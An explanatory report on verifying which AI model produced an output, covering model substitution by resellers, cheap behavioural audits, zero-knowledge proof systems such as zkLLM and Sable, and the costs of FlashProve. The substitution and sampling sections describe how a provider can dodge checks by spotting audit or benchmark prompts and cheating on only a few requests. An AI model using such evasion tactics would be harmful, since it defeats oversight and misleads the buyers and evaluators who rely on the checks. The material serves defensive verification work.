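# When Will Verifying AI Inference Be Cheap Enough for Routine Use?

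## What verified inference is and when it counts as cheap

Verified inference means running an AI model so that someone else can check that a stated model produced the output from a stated input. Inference means using a finished model, as opposed to training one. Most people who use a large model send a prompt over the internet to a company's servers and get text back, and nothing in that exchange proves which model produced the text. The prompt may also pass through a reseller or a routing service that offers many models behind one address.

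Anyone along that path can swap the model. A provider or reseller can save money by answering with a smaller model while charging for the larger one, and an intruder on the server can tamper with the reply on its way out. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users can't reliably detect this from the output. The substituted text still reads as competent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that outside evaluators also cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

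### Evidence of substitution

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) states the problem formally. The advertised model gives each possible reply y to a prompt x a probability P_spec(y|x), and the provider's servers produce that reply with probability P_actual(y|x). The provider is honest if the two agree on every prompt. Saving money is the obvious motive for a mismatch, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters costs far less to run than one with 405 billion, but an overloaded provider may also send requests to whichever variant has room.

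Resellers have ample opportunity to save money by substituting a cheaper model. Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sell Chinese customers access to Anthropic's Claude, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied such services, which it calls shadow APIs (an API is an interface through which one program calls another). It traced 17 of them to 187 academic papers and tested three closely. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official interface and about 37% through the resellers. Of 24 endpoints (addresses that each sell one named model), 11 failed a fingerprint test, which guesses the model from its replies.

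Those results are good evidence that buyers did not get the official service, but weaker evidence of what they got instead. A fingerprint match is probabilistic, as Zhang and colleagues stress, and a poor score can come from an unstable relay as well as from a cheaper model.

A provider may change what it serves openly or by accident. In September 2026, DeepSeek announced that it would send requests for its V4 Pro model to the smaller V4.1 Flash, at Flash's lower price (The AI Downside, *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash*, 2026). Anyone who had validated a product on V4 Pro was now running a different model under the old name. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped the system from picking the most likely words, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. A check on inference would have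 caught this bug even though it was unintentional.

A customer can detect crude model swaps by studying the replies. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask an endpoint to do trivial things, such as pick a number or a colour, and compare the spread of answers with that of a trusted endpoint. Their audit takes 250 requests, costs between $0.003 and $0.048 on the models they priced, and has a high detection rate when one model fully replaces another. With an audit this cheap available, more elaborate methods need a justification.

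The justification is that such audits test behaviour and can be dodged. A relay can inspect incoming prompts and send anything that looks like an audit to the real model. It can also cheat on only a few requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls this the hard and economically relevant case, because the provider still saves money while most replies are genuine. Harmless changes of settings can trigger false alarms, and subtle swaps may leave no visible trace. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell four models from compressed versions of themselves, accuracy stayed between about 49% and 52%, which is roughly chance. Even an excellent audit of an endpoint is no evidence about one particular reply.

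### How a large model runs

The cost of checking a language model's output depends on how the model produces it. A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training. To produce a token, the computer runs the text so far through many layers of multiplications by those weights, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then draws one token at random, favouring high scores, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The seed is a number that fixes the random draws, so someone else who knows it can repeat them.

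Inference has two phases. Prefill processes the prompt, whose tokens are all known and can be handled in parallel. Decode generates new tokens one at a time, since each depends on those before it. Prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decode, according to Karvonen and colleagues. Verification can use this faster phase because a checker who already has the finished reply can treat it as known text and run everything as prefill.

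Decode is slow largely because the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for every step. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that GLM-5, a large open model, has to move about 21 gigabytes to generate one token for one user at 4 bits per weight. A server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs (the processors that run most large models) can in theory move 64 terabytes a second, which caps the speed at roughly 3,000 tokens a second, and real systems run far below that. Quantization, which means storing each weight in fewer bits (say 8 or 4 instead of 16), is tempting because halving the bits halves the traffic and changes the output only slightly.

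The 21 gigabytes would be much larger if GLM-5 used all its weights for every token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits many of its weights into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The computation per token depends on how many parameters are used, but all the parameters have to fit in memory.

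"Frontier-scale" here means models with weights of up to several terabytes, spread over many GPUs. The leading closed models have no published sizes, but *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of researchers on verifying AI, describes weights of multiple terabytes. Among open models, SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up 3.2 terabytes, which would fill 40 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each and leave no room for users' data. At 4 bits, the weights take up 0.8 terabytes. Frontier use also involves long contexts. Generating each new token uses stored results for all the earlier ones, so a cost measured on a thousand tokens may not hold for a hundred thousand.

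Checking inference by repeating it is also hard because two honest runs can disagree. Computers round numbers, and the order in which a GPU adds them changes with the load on the server. This shifts the token scores slightly and occasionally changes which token is chosen. In a mixture-of-experts model, which experts handle a token can also depend on other users' requests at that moment. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with random sampling turned off, gave 80 different outputs.

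### Four ways to check

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing anything about private inputs such as the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that makes any later change detectable, and then attaches a proof to each reply. The checker still relies on the mathematics, the checking software, and someone's word that the fingerprint belongs to the right model. Surveys tend to list the trust required as "none", as *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) does, which slightly understates it. Making the proof takes the provider far more computing than producing the answer.

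The second family relies on hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that the chip signs an attestation, a statement of exactly which code is running inside, which a client can check before sending a prompt. The checker has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer and their handling of the signing keys. The checker also has to trust the data centre's physical security, because TEEs offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access. The provider has to pay for suitable machines and accept some loss of speed.

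Optimistic verification accepts every result unless a challenger disputes it within a set time and shows it to be wrong, so most answers need no proof. The checker has to trust that at least one honest party is watching and able to object. That party bears the cost of watching unless the system rewards it. The user has to wait for the dispute window to close. The usual window is about seven days, according to dcolley, so a chat reply can't be treated as settled when it arrives.

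Recomputation, the simplest of the four, means running all or part of the model again on another machine and comparing the results. The checker has to trust that machine, as well as the threshold used to separate rounding noise from a real difference. Whoever reruns the model pays for it, but usually less than the first run cost, because prefill can process the existing output tokens in parallel. Anyone can rerun an open model, but a closed model has to be rerun on a machine belonging to the provider or to an auditor whom the provider allows to access the weights.

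### Integrity, privacy and truth

All four families aim at integrity, the assurance that the right model ran. Kind (2025), in *What Does Verifiable Inference Get You?*, divides this into four parts: the model received the prompt the user sent, the provider used the requested settings, the provider ran the requested model, and the text came back unaltered. The division is useful because a provider can meet one condition and fail another, for example by running the requested model but adding a hidden instruction before the user's prompt.

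Verifying inference is separate from keeping it private. A zero-knowledge proof hides the model's weights from the checker, but the provider still has to read the prompt to answer it. Only hardware-based methods can hide the prompt from the machine's operator. Recomputation makes privacy worse because a second party sees the conversation, and a challenger in a dispute system often needs the same access.

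Verification does not establish that a model's output is true. If a model invents a court case, the proof that the inference ran correctly is still valid. Verification can show an auditor that the model in service is the one that passed a safety evaluation, but the evaluators still have to judge whether that evaluation was any good.

### Three tests of cheapness

To compare such different methods, one needs a common unit. The overhead ratio r is the extra computing time spent on verification divided by the computing time of the inference itself, so r = 1 doubles the cost. The sampling rate p is the fraction of requests that somebody actually checks. Averaged over all requests, verification multiplies the cost of inference by

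1 + p·r.

If r = 80, checking every request raises the bill to 81 times the original, while checking one request in a thousand raises it to only 1.08 times.

The formula uses the same cost for an hour on the checking machine as for an hour on the serving machine, and it omits work that the provider must do for every request whether or not anyone checks it, such as keeping records. The ratio also depends on how busy the server is. A busier server spends less GPU time per token, which lowers the denominator and raises the ratio for the same proof. This is why Pogorelec reports both 72 and 94 for FlashProve, Anthropic's proof system for a 400-billion-parameter model.

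The forecast will apply three tests.

| Kind of use | Requests verified | Limit on total cost | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | All | 1.1 times the original | r ≤ 0.1 |
| Opt-in | Those the buyer selects | 2 times, for those requests | r ≤ 1 |
| Sampled | A random fraction p | 1.1 times, averaged over all | p·r ≤ 0.1 |

Default use, in which verification runs in the background without anyone asking for it, is the harder standard to meet. Opt-in use suits buyers with a particular reason to care, such as the evaluators, customers of routing services and regulators listed in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). The limits of 10% and twofold are conventions, and there is no market evidence of how much extra cost buyers will accept. Someone who prefers 20% to 10% can double the permitted r in the first test and the permitted p·r in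 the third, but this seldom changes the verdict for methods whose costs differ by factors of hundreds. None of the tests covers delay, which needs to be mentioned separately wherever it matters.

### What sampling catches

Any method passes the sampled test if p is small enough, so the test also has to account for how much assurance a given p provides.

Suppose a provider gives m false answers, and each has an independent chance p of being chosen for a check that never misses. All m escape with probability (1 − p)^m, so the chance of catching at least one is

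1 − (1 − p)^m.

If p = 1/1,000, a single false answer has a 0.1% chance of being caught. The chance of catching at least one is about 10% after a hundred false answers, 95% after 3,000, and 99% after 4,600. For small p, it takes about 3/p false answers to reach 95%. If the provider uses its whole 10% allowance on checking, then p = 0.1/r, and reaching 95% takes about 30r false answers. That is about 30 for a method with r = 1, 2,400 for r = 80, and 300,000 for r = 10,000. Sampling can keep a method with a high r within the allowance, but the method then takes longer to expose fraud.

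The chance of detection depends on the number of false answers, whatever their share of traffic. A provider that swaps the model on 1% of requests needs 300,000 requests to give 3,000 false answers. A large service may handle that many within hours, but a small customer may never send them. Customers can therefore improve their chances by sharing results. At p = 1/1,000, a customer who receives 30 false replies has a 3% chance of catching one, while a hundred such customers who share their results have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Systematic faults, such as a wrongly quantized model on every server, show up quickly. An intruder who alters only one important reply will almost certainly escape detection, so anyone worried about that needs a check on the reply itself.

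The formula also assumes that the provider cannot tell which answers will be checked. If it can, the formula no longer holds, because the provider can run the real model on those requests and a cheaper one on all the others without ever being caught. Cai and colleagues describe this attack for known benchmark questions, which the provider recognises and routes to the real model.

To prevent this, the provider must follow each answer immediately with a commitment that fixes the prompt, the model and the reply. The checker draws the sample only after receiving the commitment, using randomness that the provider can neither predict nor influence. For each request drawn, the provider must open the commitment and supply the evidence. A refusal has to count as a failed check, because otherwise a cheating provider would claim to have lost the file whenever a request it had cheated on was drawn.

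## zkLLM, zkGPT and DeepProve, zero-knowledge proofs for models up to 13 billion parameters

In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider is the prover, who produces the evidence, and whoever checks it is the verifier. In 2024, one GPU took 13 minutes to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over a prompt. The same GPU can run that pass without a proof in under a second.

### Turning a model into exact arithmetic

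Nearly all large language models are transformers, and most of the arithmetic in their layers is matrix multiplication. The remaining steps are non-linear, meaning here that additions and multiplications alone cannot reproduce them. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, an activation function such as GELU applies a curved function to each value, and normalization divides a row by its typical size. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

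The prover first commits to the weights, once per model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes two common kinds of commitment, one built from a tree of hashes and one from a weighted sum of points on an elliptic curve. Both let the prover reveal selected values later, with evidence that they belong to the committed data.

Next the prover runs the model in whole numbers, because a proof system checks exact equations and the rounded decimals that GPUs normally use do not satisfy them. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore converts every weight and intermediate result to a 16-bit integer. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, the set of remainders after division by a large prime p, where division never produces a fraction. With p = 7, for example, 3 × 5 = 15 leaves the remainder 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5.

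The prime has to be larger than any value the model can produce. Otherwise values could wrap around, and a dishonest prover could exploit that. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, calculates that a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach 2^29, which leaves little room below a 31-bit prime. zkLLM and zkGPT use primes of roughly 255 bits, which prevents overflow but makes each multiplication slow, because the processor has to build it from many smaller ones.

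After the run, the prover also commits to the witness, a record of every intermediate value. Each request needs a new witness, but one commitment to the weights serves all users. The proof covers the integer model, so a provider who normally serves a floating-point version would be proving something about a slightly different model. The difference can be small. Qu and colleagues measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) on one standard data set and found 29.5 for their integer GPT-2 and 29.3 for the original.

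### A sumcheck by hand

A sumcheck lets the verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose one entry of a matrix product is the dot product of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 3, 2, 4), and the prover states that it equals 29. Number the four positions in binary, as (x, y) = (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The formulas

a(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y

b(x, y) = 1 + x + 2y

then give the two lists at those four positions, and they also have values elsewhere, at (3,5) for instance. Any list of 2^n numbers has exactly one formula of this kind, in n variables with none of them squared. Mathematicians call it the list's multilinear extension. The prover's statement is now that a·b, added up over the four positions, gives 29.

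In the first round the prover leaves x open, adds up over y = 0 and y = 1, and sends the resulting polynomial:

g₁(x) = a(x,0)·b(x,0) + a(x,1)·b(x,1) = 4x² + 11x + 7.

The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 7 + 22 = 29. It then draws a random number, say 3, and computes g₁(3) = 76. This reduces the statement about four terms to a statement about two, that a·b at x = 3, summed over y, equals 76.

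In the second round the prover sends

g₂(y) = a(3,y)·b(3,y) = 2y² + 18y + 28.

The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 28 + 48 = 76. It then draws another number, say 5, and gets g₂(5) = 168. Finally, it obtains a(3,5) = 12 and b(3,5) = 14 and confirms that 12 × 14 = 168.

If the prover falsely claims that the sum is 30, it has to send a polynomial other than the true g₁ to pass the first check, such as 4x² + 12x + 7. At x = 3 this polynomial gives 79 instead of the correct 76, so the prover has another false claim to prove in the next round. The last check exposes the lie because the commitments have already fixed a and b. The lie goes undetected only if the verifier happens to draw a point where the false and true polynomials agree. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so the chance of this is negligible in a field with about 2^254 elements. Each round halves the number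 of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds.

### Why proving a matrix product takes less work than computing it

The product C of two n×n matrices A and B has n² entries, each a sum of n products, so computing it in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. A separate sumcheck for every entry would save nothing. Instead the verifier draws a random weight u_i for each row and v_j for each column and asks about one weighted total of all the entries. By the definition of a matrix product,

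Σ_i Σ_j u_i·C_ij·v_j = Σ_k (Σ_i u_i·A_ik) · (Σ_j B_kj·v_j).

For each k, the first bracket is a weighted sum of one column of A, and the second is a weighted sum of one row of B. Computing all these sums takes about 2n² multiplications. This leaves a sum of n terms, which a sumcheck handles with work proportional to n. The prover already has C from running the model, so it never multiplies the matrices again. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides of the equation differ for almost every choice of weights.

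For n = 4,096, computing the product takes 69 billion multiplications, while computing the brackets takes 34 million, about 2,000 times fewer. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) gets the same saving with powers of a single random number as the weights. It targets DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

Proving is still slow, partly because the 34 million multiplications use a large field, which makes each one slow, while AI chips have special units for small, fast multiplications. The saving also depends on how much text the model processes at once. For s tokens, the model multiplies an s×n matrix by an n×n weight matrix, which takes s·n² multiplications. The proof takes about n² for the weights plus some multiples of s·n. With a single token the saving disappears, but with 2,048 tokens the n² multiplications for the weights are spread across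 all of them. In practice, Xia and colleagues found that doubling zkLLM's prompt from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens multiplied its proving time by only 1.42.

### Lookup tables for the non-linear steps

For softmax and the other non-linear steps, the prover writes down the result and proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, build their version on an identity between fractions. Let S be the list of values looked up, T the table, and m_j the number of times row j occurs in S. Everything in S comes from T exactly when some choice of m satisfies

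Σ_i 1/(X + S_i) = Σ_j m_j/(X + T_j).

With S = (2, 2, 5) and T = (2, 3, 5), the counts m = (2, 0, 1) make both sides equal. If the prover puts a 4 in S, the left side gains the fraction 1/(X + 4), which no choice of counts can reproduce on the right. The verifier tests the identity at one random X, using a sumcheck to verify the sums. For a function, the table holds input-output pairs, and random multipliers combine each pair into one number.

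Softmax is hard to put in a lookup table because each output depends on a whole row of scores. Qu and colleagues calculate that a table covering rows of 32 scores with 16 bits each would need 2^512 entries. Sun and colleagues avoid this by first shifting each row by a constant so that the exponentials of the scores add up to 1, which leaves the softmax unchanged and removes the division. They then split each score into digits that can be looked up separately, which works because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. A 24-bit score becomes three 8-bit digits, so three tables of 256 entries replace one with 16.8 million. Proving the shift would be hard, but the proof only has to show that the exponentials in each row add up to 1.

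Square roots need no table of their own. The prover supplies a rounded root q of x, and the verifier checks that

(2q − 1)² ≤ 4x < (2q + 1)².

For x = 18 and q = 4, this becomes 49 ≤ 72 < 81, which is true. For q = 5, it would require 81 ≤ 72, which is false. Qu and colleagues handle division the same way and prove the inequalities using lookups of small numbers.

The main burden is the number of these inequalities. Multiplying two 16-bit integers gives a 32-bit one, so the model has to round results back to 16 bits throughout, and the prover has to show that each rounding was right. Qu and colleagues merge neighbouring steps to round less often, but lookups still took 12.1 of the 21.8 seconds of their GPT-2 proof.

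### Opening the commitments

At the end of each sumcheck, the verifier needs to check values such as a(3,5). For intermediate values, the prover can pass the check back to the layer that produced them or answer it from the committed witness. For weights, the prover opens the commitment at that one point. This lets the verifier confirm that the committed weights were used in the product without receiving the matrices.

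Most of these protocols start as an exchange in which the verifier sends the prover random numbers. To turn the exchange into a file that anyone can check later, the prover derives the numbers by hashing everything sent so far. This works because changing an earlier message changes all the numbers that follow.

Every opening reveals a number that depends on the model's weights, so a system must also mask these numbers with random values to keep the weights hidden. Solberg's system, Sable, does not mask them, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model's weights.

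### The record from 2023 to 2025

In early 2023, Cao, Cosby and colleagues timed six proof systems on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks without attention, in *The Cost of Intelligence*. They wrote that proving means "on the order of a 1000x compute blowup", but the timings they gave just before that were about 0.008 seconds to run a small network and 0.6 seconds to prove the run with zkCNN, a sumcheck-based system. That is a ratio of 75, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out. The 1000x figure is therefore a poor starting point for a trend, and even the ratio of 75 comes from a network far simpler than a language model.

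GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, became the usual language model for testing proof systems. Qu and colleagues compared several systems on it. ZKML, a 2024 system that compiles a model into a general-purpose proof, took 4,026 seconds on 32 processor threads. Another system took 112 seconds but required the prover and verifier to exchange 2.24 gigabytes of data. zkLLM took 15.8 seconds on an A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. zkGPT took 21.8 seconds on a 16-core CPU and produced a 101-kilobyte proof. In the three years to May 2026, the time to prove one GPT-2 token fell from about 3,600 seconds to 1.5 seconds.

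zkLLM was also the first of these systems to reach models that people would want to use. Sun and colleagues proved a pass of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters over a 2,048-token prompt in 803 seconds on one A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, and checking it took between one and three seconds. Committing to the weights beforehand took 986 seconds, once. Other researchers, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), ran the published code on the 7-billion-parameter version and measured 388 seconds, which fits the original figures.

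At two operations per parameter and token, the pass takes about 5 × 10^13 operations. An A100 can do at most 3.1 × 10^14 a second, so the pass takes about 0.16 seconds at best. The proof took a few thousand times as long, so the overhead for a large language model in 2024 was higher than the folklore figure of 1000.

zkPyTorch, a 2025 compiler that turns ordinary model code into provable form, appears in noze's survey at 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. That was on a single processor core, and the developers described no experimental setup. A reply of 1,000 tokens would keep the core busy for more than 41 hours. In Polyhedra's *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI* the company behind zkPyTorch later described proving several generated tokens of Gemma 3, a Google model, in one batch.

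### One token or a whole reply

Batching addresses a serious limitation of the earlier systems. A model generates one token per pass, so a proof of one pass certifies at most one new token, however long the prompt. Certifying a 512-token reply with zkLLM or zkGPT would therefore take 512 proofs, each over a longer text than the last.

Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, call zkGPT a "proof-of-concept partial implementation for a single token" and write that zkLLM covers only selected components such as softmax. Their description of zkLLM seems too harsh, since Sun and colleagues also prove the matrix products and report a time for a full pass through the 13-billion-parameter model.

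Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) object more precisely in *zkAgent* that earlier proofs cover the transformer's layers but not the input and output steps on either side. At the input, the model replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, which zkLLM and zkGPT take as given. Unless the verifier can separately confirm that the embeddings match the prompt, a provider could run the right model on a different prompt. At the output, somebody still has to check that the token sent to the user follows from the final scores.

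DeepProve and zkAgent close both gaps. They avoid the 512 proofs by running the finished reply through the model as prefill. That single pass reproduces the scores from which the model chose each token, so one proof can cover the whole reply.

Gailly and colleagues report peak rates of 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, both on CPU servers. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. The documentation for Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve* gives 67 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 27 for Gemma 3, using 512-token sequences on a 24-core server with 504 gigabytes of memory. The proof runs from the embeddings to the choice of the highest-scoring token, so it does not cover replies whose tokens are sampled at random, which is how chat services usually generate text.

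Gailly and colleagues raised the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute by spreading the work over several machines. This shortens the wait for customers, but the extra machines cost money, so the single-machine rates are a better guide to cost. It is also unclear which models DeepProve can handle. Lagrange Labs lists Llama 2 among the models confirmed to work, but a 7-billion-parameter model failed in every configuration Xia and colleagues tried. With Gemma 3, the memory needed on the host machine grew from 60 gigabytes for 64 tokens to 260 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens.

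zkAgent is about as fast, at 0.40 seconds per token for a 512-token GPT-2 transcript on a CPU server, and the verifier needs 0.42 seconds. It is built for agents, models that call outside tools while they work, and adds evidence that each tool result is genuine. Wang and colleagues proved a complete coding-assistant session in 99.74 seconds. The model involved in their main test is still tiny by current standards. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLLM*, take a more modular route and build a separate protocol for each kind of operation, which they then combine into a proof of a whole model.

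Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves each layer separately and links the proofs through commitments to the values passed between layers, so that different machines can work on different layers. The measurements come from one CPU with 64 gigabytes of memory:

- The feed-forward half of a layer took 6.3 seconds, or 43 with setup.
- The attention half took 0.9 seconds at width 16 (16 numbers per token) and 184 seconds at width 256.
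- The largest complete layer had width 128 and took 94 seconds. At width 256 the machine ran out of memory.

GPT-2 has width 768, so every NanoZK figure for the full model is a projection. Wang projects 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, about 14 minutes for all twelve layers in sequence, and about 2 minutes on twelve GPUs. The projection assumes that a GPU would be 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPU, and the 25 seconds it gives for attention seems to be based on a speedup of 30. The circuit for width 768 is four times the size of the one for width 256, so it would take about 740 seconds on the CPU, which a speedup of 30 would reduce to 25 seconds and a speedup of 15 to 49.

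In November 2026 Sable showed that the same techniques could prove models with well over 13 billion parameters. Solberg proved the computation of Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds, using one RTX PRO 6000, an NVIDIA workstation and server GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. That costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. The proof covers every generated token, the rule for when to stop, and random sampling from an agreed seed.

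Sable has three drawbacks compared with zkLLM. It hides nothing, which restricts it to open models and trusted auditors, and its proof takes up 135 megabytes. It also requires the provider to run an integer model, whose top choice matches the ordinary 16-bit model's at only 86.3% of positions, although scores on two question sets, measured on newer Qwen models, stayed within two percentage points. Other 2026 provers also handled models with more than 13 billion parameters, including Attestable's and Anthropic's FlashProve.

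### Why seconds per token do not compare

Dividing the reported times by the number of tokens gives a table that invites the wrong conclusions.

| System | Model and parameters | Hardware | Seconds per token | Tokens counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | A100 GPU | 0.39 | Prompt tokens in one pass |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | 16-core CPU | 0.68 | Tokens in one pass, assuming 32 |
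| zkPyTorch | Llama 3, 8 billion | One CPU core | 150 | Not specified |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | 0.34 | Whole sequence |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 0.70 | Whole sequence |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | 0.40 | Whole transcript of 512 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 0.023 | Whole sequence of 4,096 |

zkLLM and DeepProve seem to be level, but zkLLM's model has about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Per parameter it is roughly 90 times as fast, and part of that comes from using a GPU.

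Estimates of zkGPT's proving time per token vary even more, because they count tokens differently. Qu and colleagues do not state how long their input was. Xia and colleagues inferred 32 tokens from the size of the matrices, which gives 0.68 seconds per token. Lagrange Labs counts only the one new token that the pass produces and credits zkGPT with 0.05 tokens per second, or about 20 seconds per token. Wang and colleagues consider a 512-token transcript, for which zkGPT would have to prove a growing text repeatedly. Their speedup of 767 times implies that zkGPT takes about 307 seconds per token. Each figure is correct for its way of counting, and DeepProve's speedup of 20 to 60 times over earlier work needs to be read with these differences in mind.

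Adjusting for hardware is also difficult. Qu and colleagues argue that zkGPT would probably beat zkLLM on equal machines, since an A100 has 30 times the computing power of their CPU. But most of that power comes from units built for small, fast multiplications. Xia and colleagues note that provers didn't use those units until very recently, so the 30-fold figure overstates zkLLM's hardware advantage.

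The systems also differ in one-time setup. Xia and colleagues found that setup for DeepProve took between 295 and 460 seconds, longer than the 270 seconds needed to produce a proof for a 64-token prompt. A provider can ignore the setup time when it is spread over millions of requests, but it matters to an auditor who tests a model only once.

The overhead ratio r avoids much of this trouble because it compares the proof with an ordinary run of the same model over the same text. Few of these researchers report it, but Solberg finds a ratio of 41 to 50 for Qwen2.5-32B when the integer model runs on Sable's own serving software. Against a well-optimized 8-bit server on the same GPU, the ratio for a 4,096-token request rises to about 90.

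## FlashProve proves a 400-billion-parameter model on one GPU

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. On a single H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second while keeping the weights secret. According to Constantin, the only earlier proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, or about 51 seconds per token.

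That makes FlashProve more than 5,000 times as fast, though a factor of six comes from proving 24 requests together. On a single request, it proves 17 tokens a second, about 900 times the earlier rate. Any difference in hardware would change both speedups.

### One commitment for 16 million requests

Before serving any requests, the provider commits to the weights. Pogorelec reports that this takes about 39 minutes per model and covers roughly 16 million requests. That averages about 0.15 milliseconds of GPU time per request, while the proof itself takes more than nine seconds. An H100 producing proofs nonstop would need over four years to reach 16 million requests. The provider needs a new commitment after that, or earlier if it changes the weights.

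The limit of 16 million probably comes from the need for secrecy. The prover has to mask whatever each proof opens, and a fixed supply of random values can mask only a limited number of openings.

FlashProve relies on hash functions, whereas zkLLM uses elliptic curves. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that FlashProve starts from an interactive oracle proof, a protocol in which the prover writes out long tables of numbers and the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen entries. The prover fixes each table with a tree of hashes, so it cannot alter an entry after learning which ones the verifier will read. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the hash function is BLAKE2 and that one inference involves about 2,000 sumchecks. A large quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, but no known quantum attack would break a good hash function, so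 FlashProve's proofs should remain secure.

Hash-based proofs are large, however, because every opened entry must come with the hashes that connect it to the top of its tree. In a table with a billion entries, a single number needs 30 hashes, or about a kilobyte. FlashProve's proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, about a hundred times as large as zkLLM's. A provider that kept the proofs for a million such requests would need 19 terabytes of storage.

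### Proving replies in batches

The provider serves replies as usual, and users can read them long before the proofs exist. The prover later runs the finished text through the model as prefill, as DeepProve and zkAgent do, so the prover can collect requests and prove them together.

Maverick's design keeps the work per token low. Each layer that uses experts has 128 of them, and each token goes to only a few. The proof has to cover the choice of experts and the multiplications that took place, but not the experts that the token skipped. The work per token therefore scales with the number of active parameters, which is 17 billion, or about 4% of the total.

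A whole batch still needs nearly all the weights. Twenty-four requests of 1,024 tokens contain 24,576 tokens, so each expert in a layer receives nearly 200 on average. 杨 writes that the weights take up 232 gigabytes, but an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. FlashProve therefore stores the weights in the host machine's ordinary memory and moves them to the GPU one segment at a time. It needs about 290 gigabytes of host memory. The GPU does the calculations and cryptographic encoding for each segment, then frees the space for the next.

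Requests in a batch share the work on the weights, so larger batches take less work per token. Razzaq reports the measured rates in this table, and the other columns are calculated from them. The last column compares each rate with ordinary serving of Maverick on the same kind of GPU.

| Requests per batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch | GPU time per request | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
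| 1 | 17.41 | 59 seconds | 59 seconds | About 460 |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 seconds | 9.2 seconds | 72 |
| 64 | 123.31 | 531 seconds | 8.3 seconds | About 65 |

The first two rows fit a formula of about 52 seconds per batch plus 7 seconds per request. It predicts 503 seconds for a batch of 64, close to the 531 measured. The 52 seconds are presumably spent on the weights, and larger batches spread that time over more requests. Each request still adds 7 seconds, so even an enormous batch would stay below about 145 tokens a second, with a ratio of about 55. In practice memory runs out sooner, since the repository's performance guide lists batches of 64 as unreliable on 80-gigabyte cards.

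A customer who wants a proof quickly can get one in about a minute, but pays for six times as much GPU time as a customer whose request is proved in a batch of 24. The batch takes nearly four minutes, plus the time it takes to collect 24 requests.

### Checking a proof

The checker downloads 6.5 megabytes once per commitment and one proof per request. Verification needs no GPU and takes 21 seconds on one processor thread or 17 seconds on 24. Since extra threads barely speed up a single check, checking many proofs in parallel, one per thread, is faster. With enough memory, 24 threads could check slightly more than one proof per second this way.

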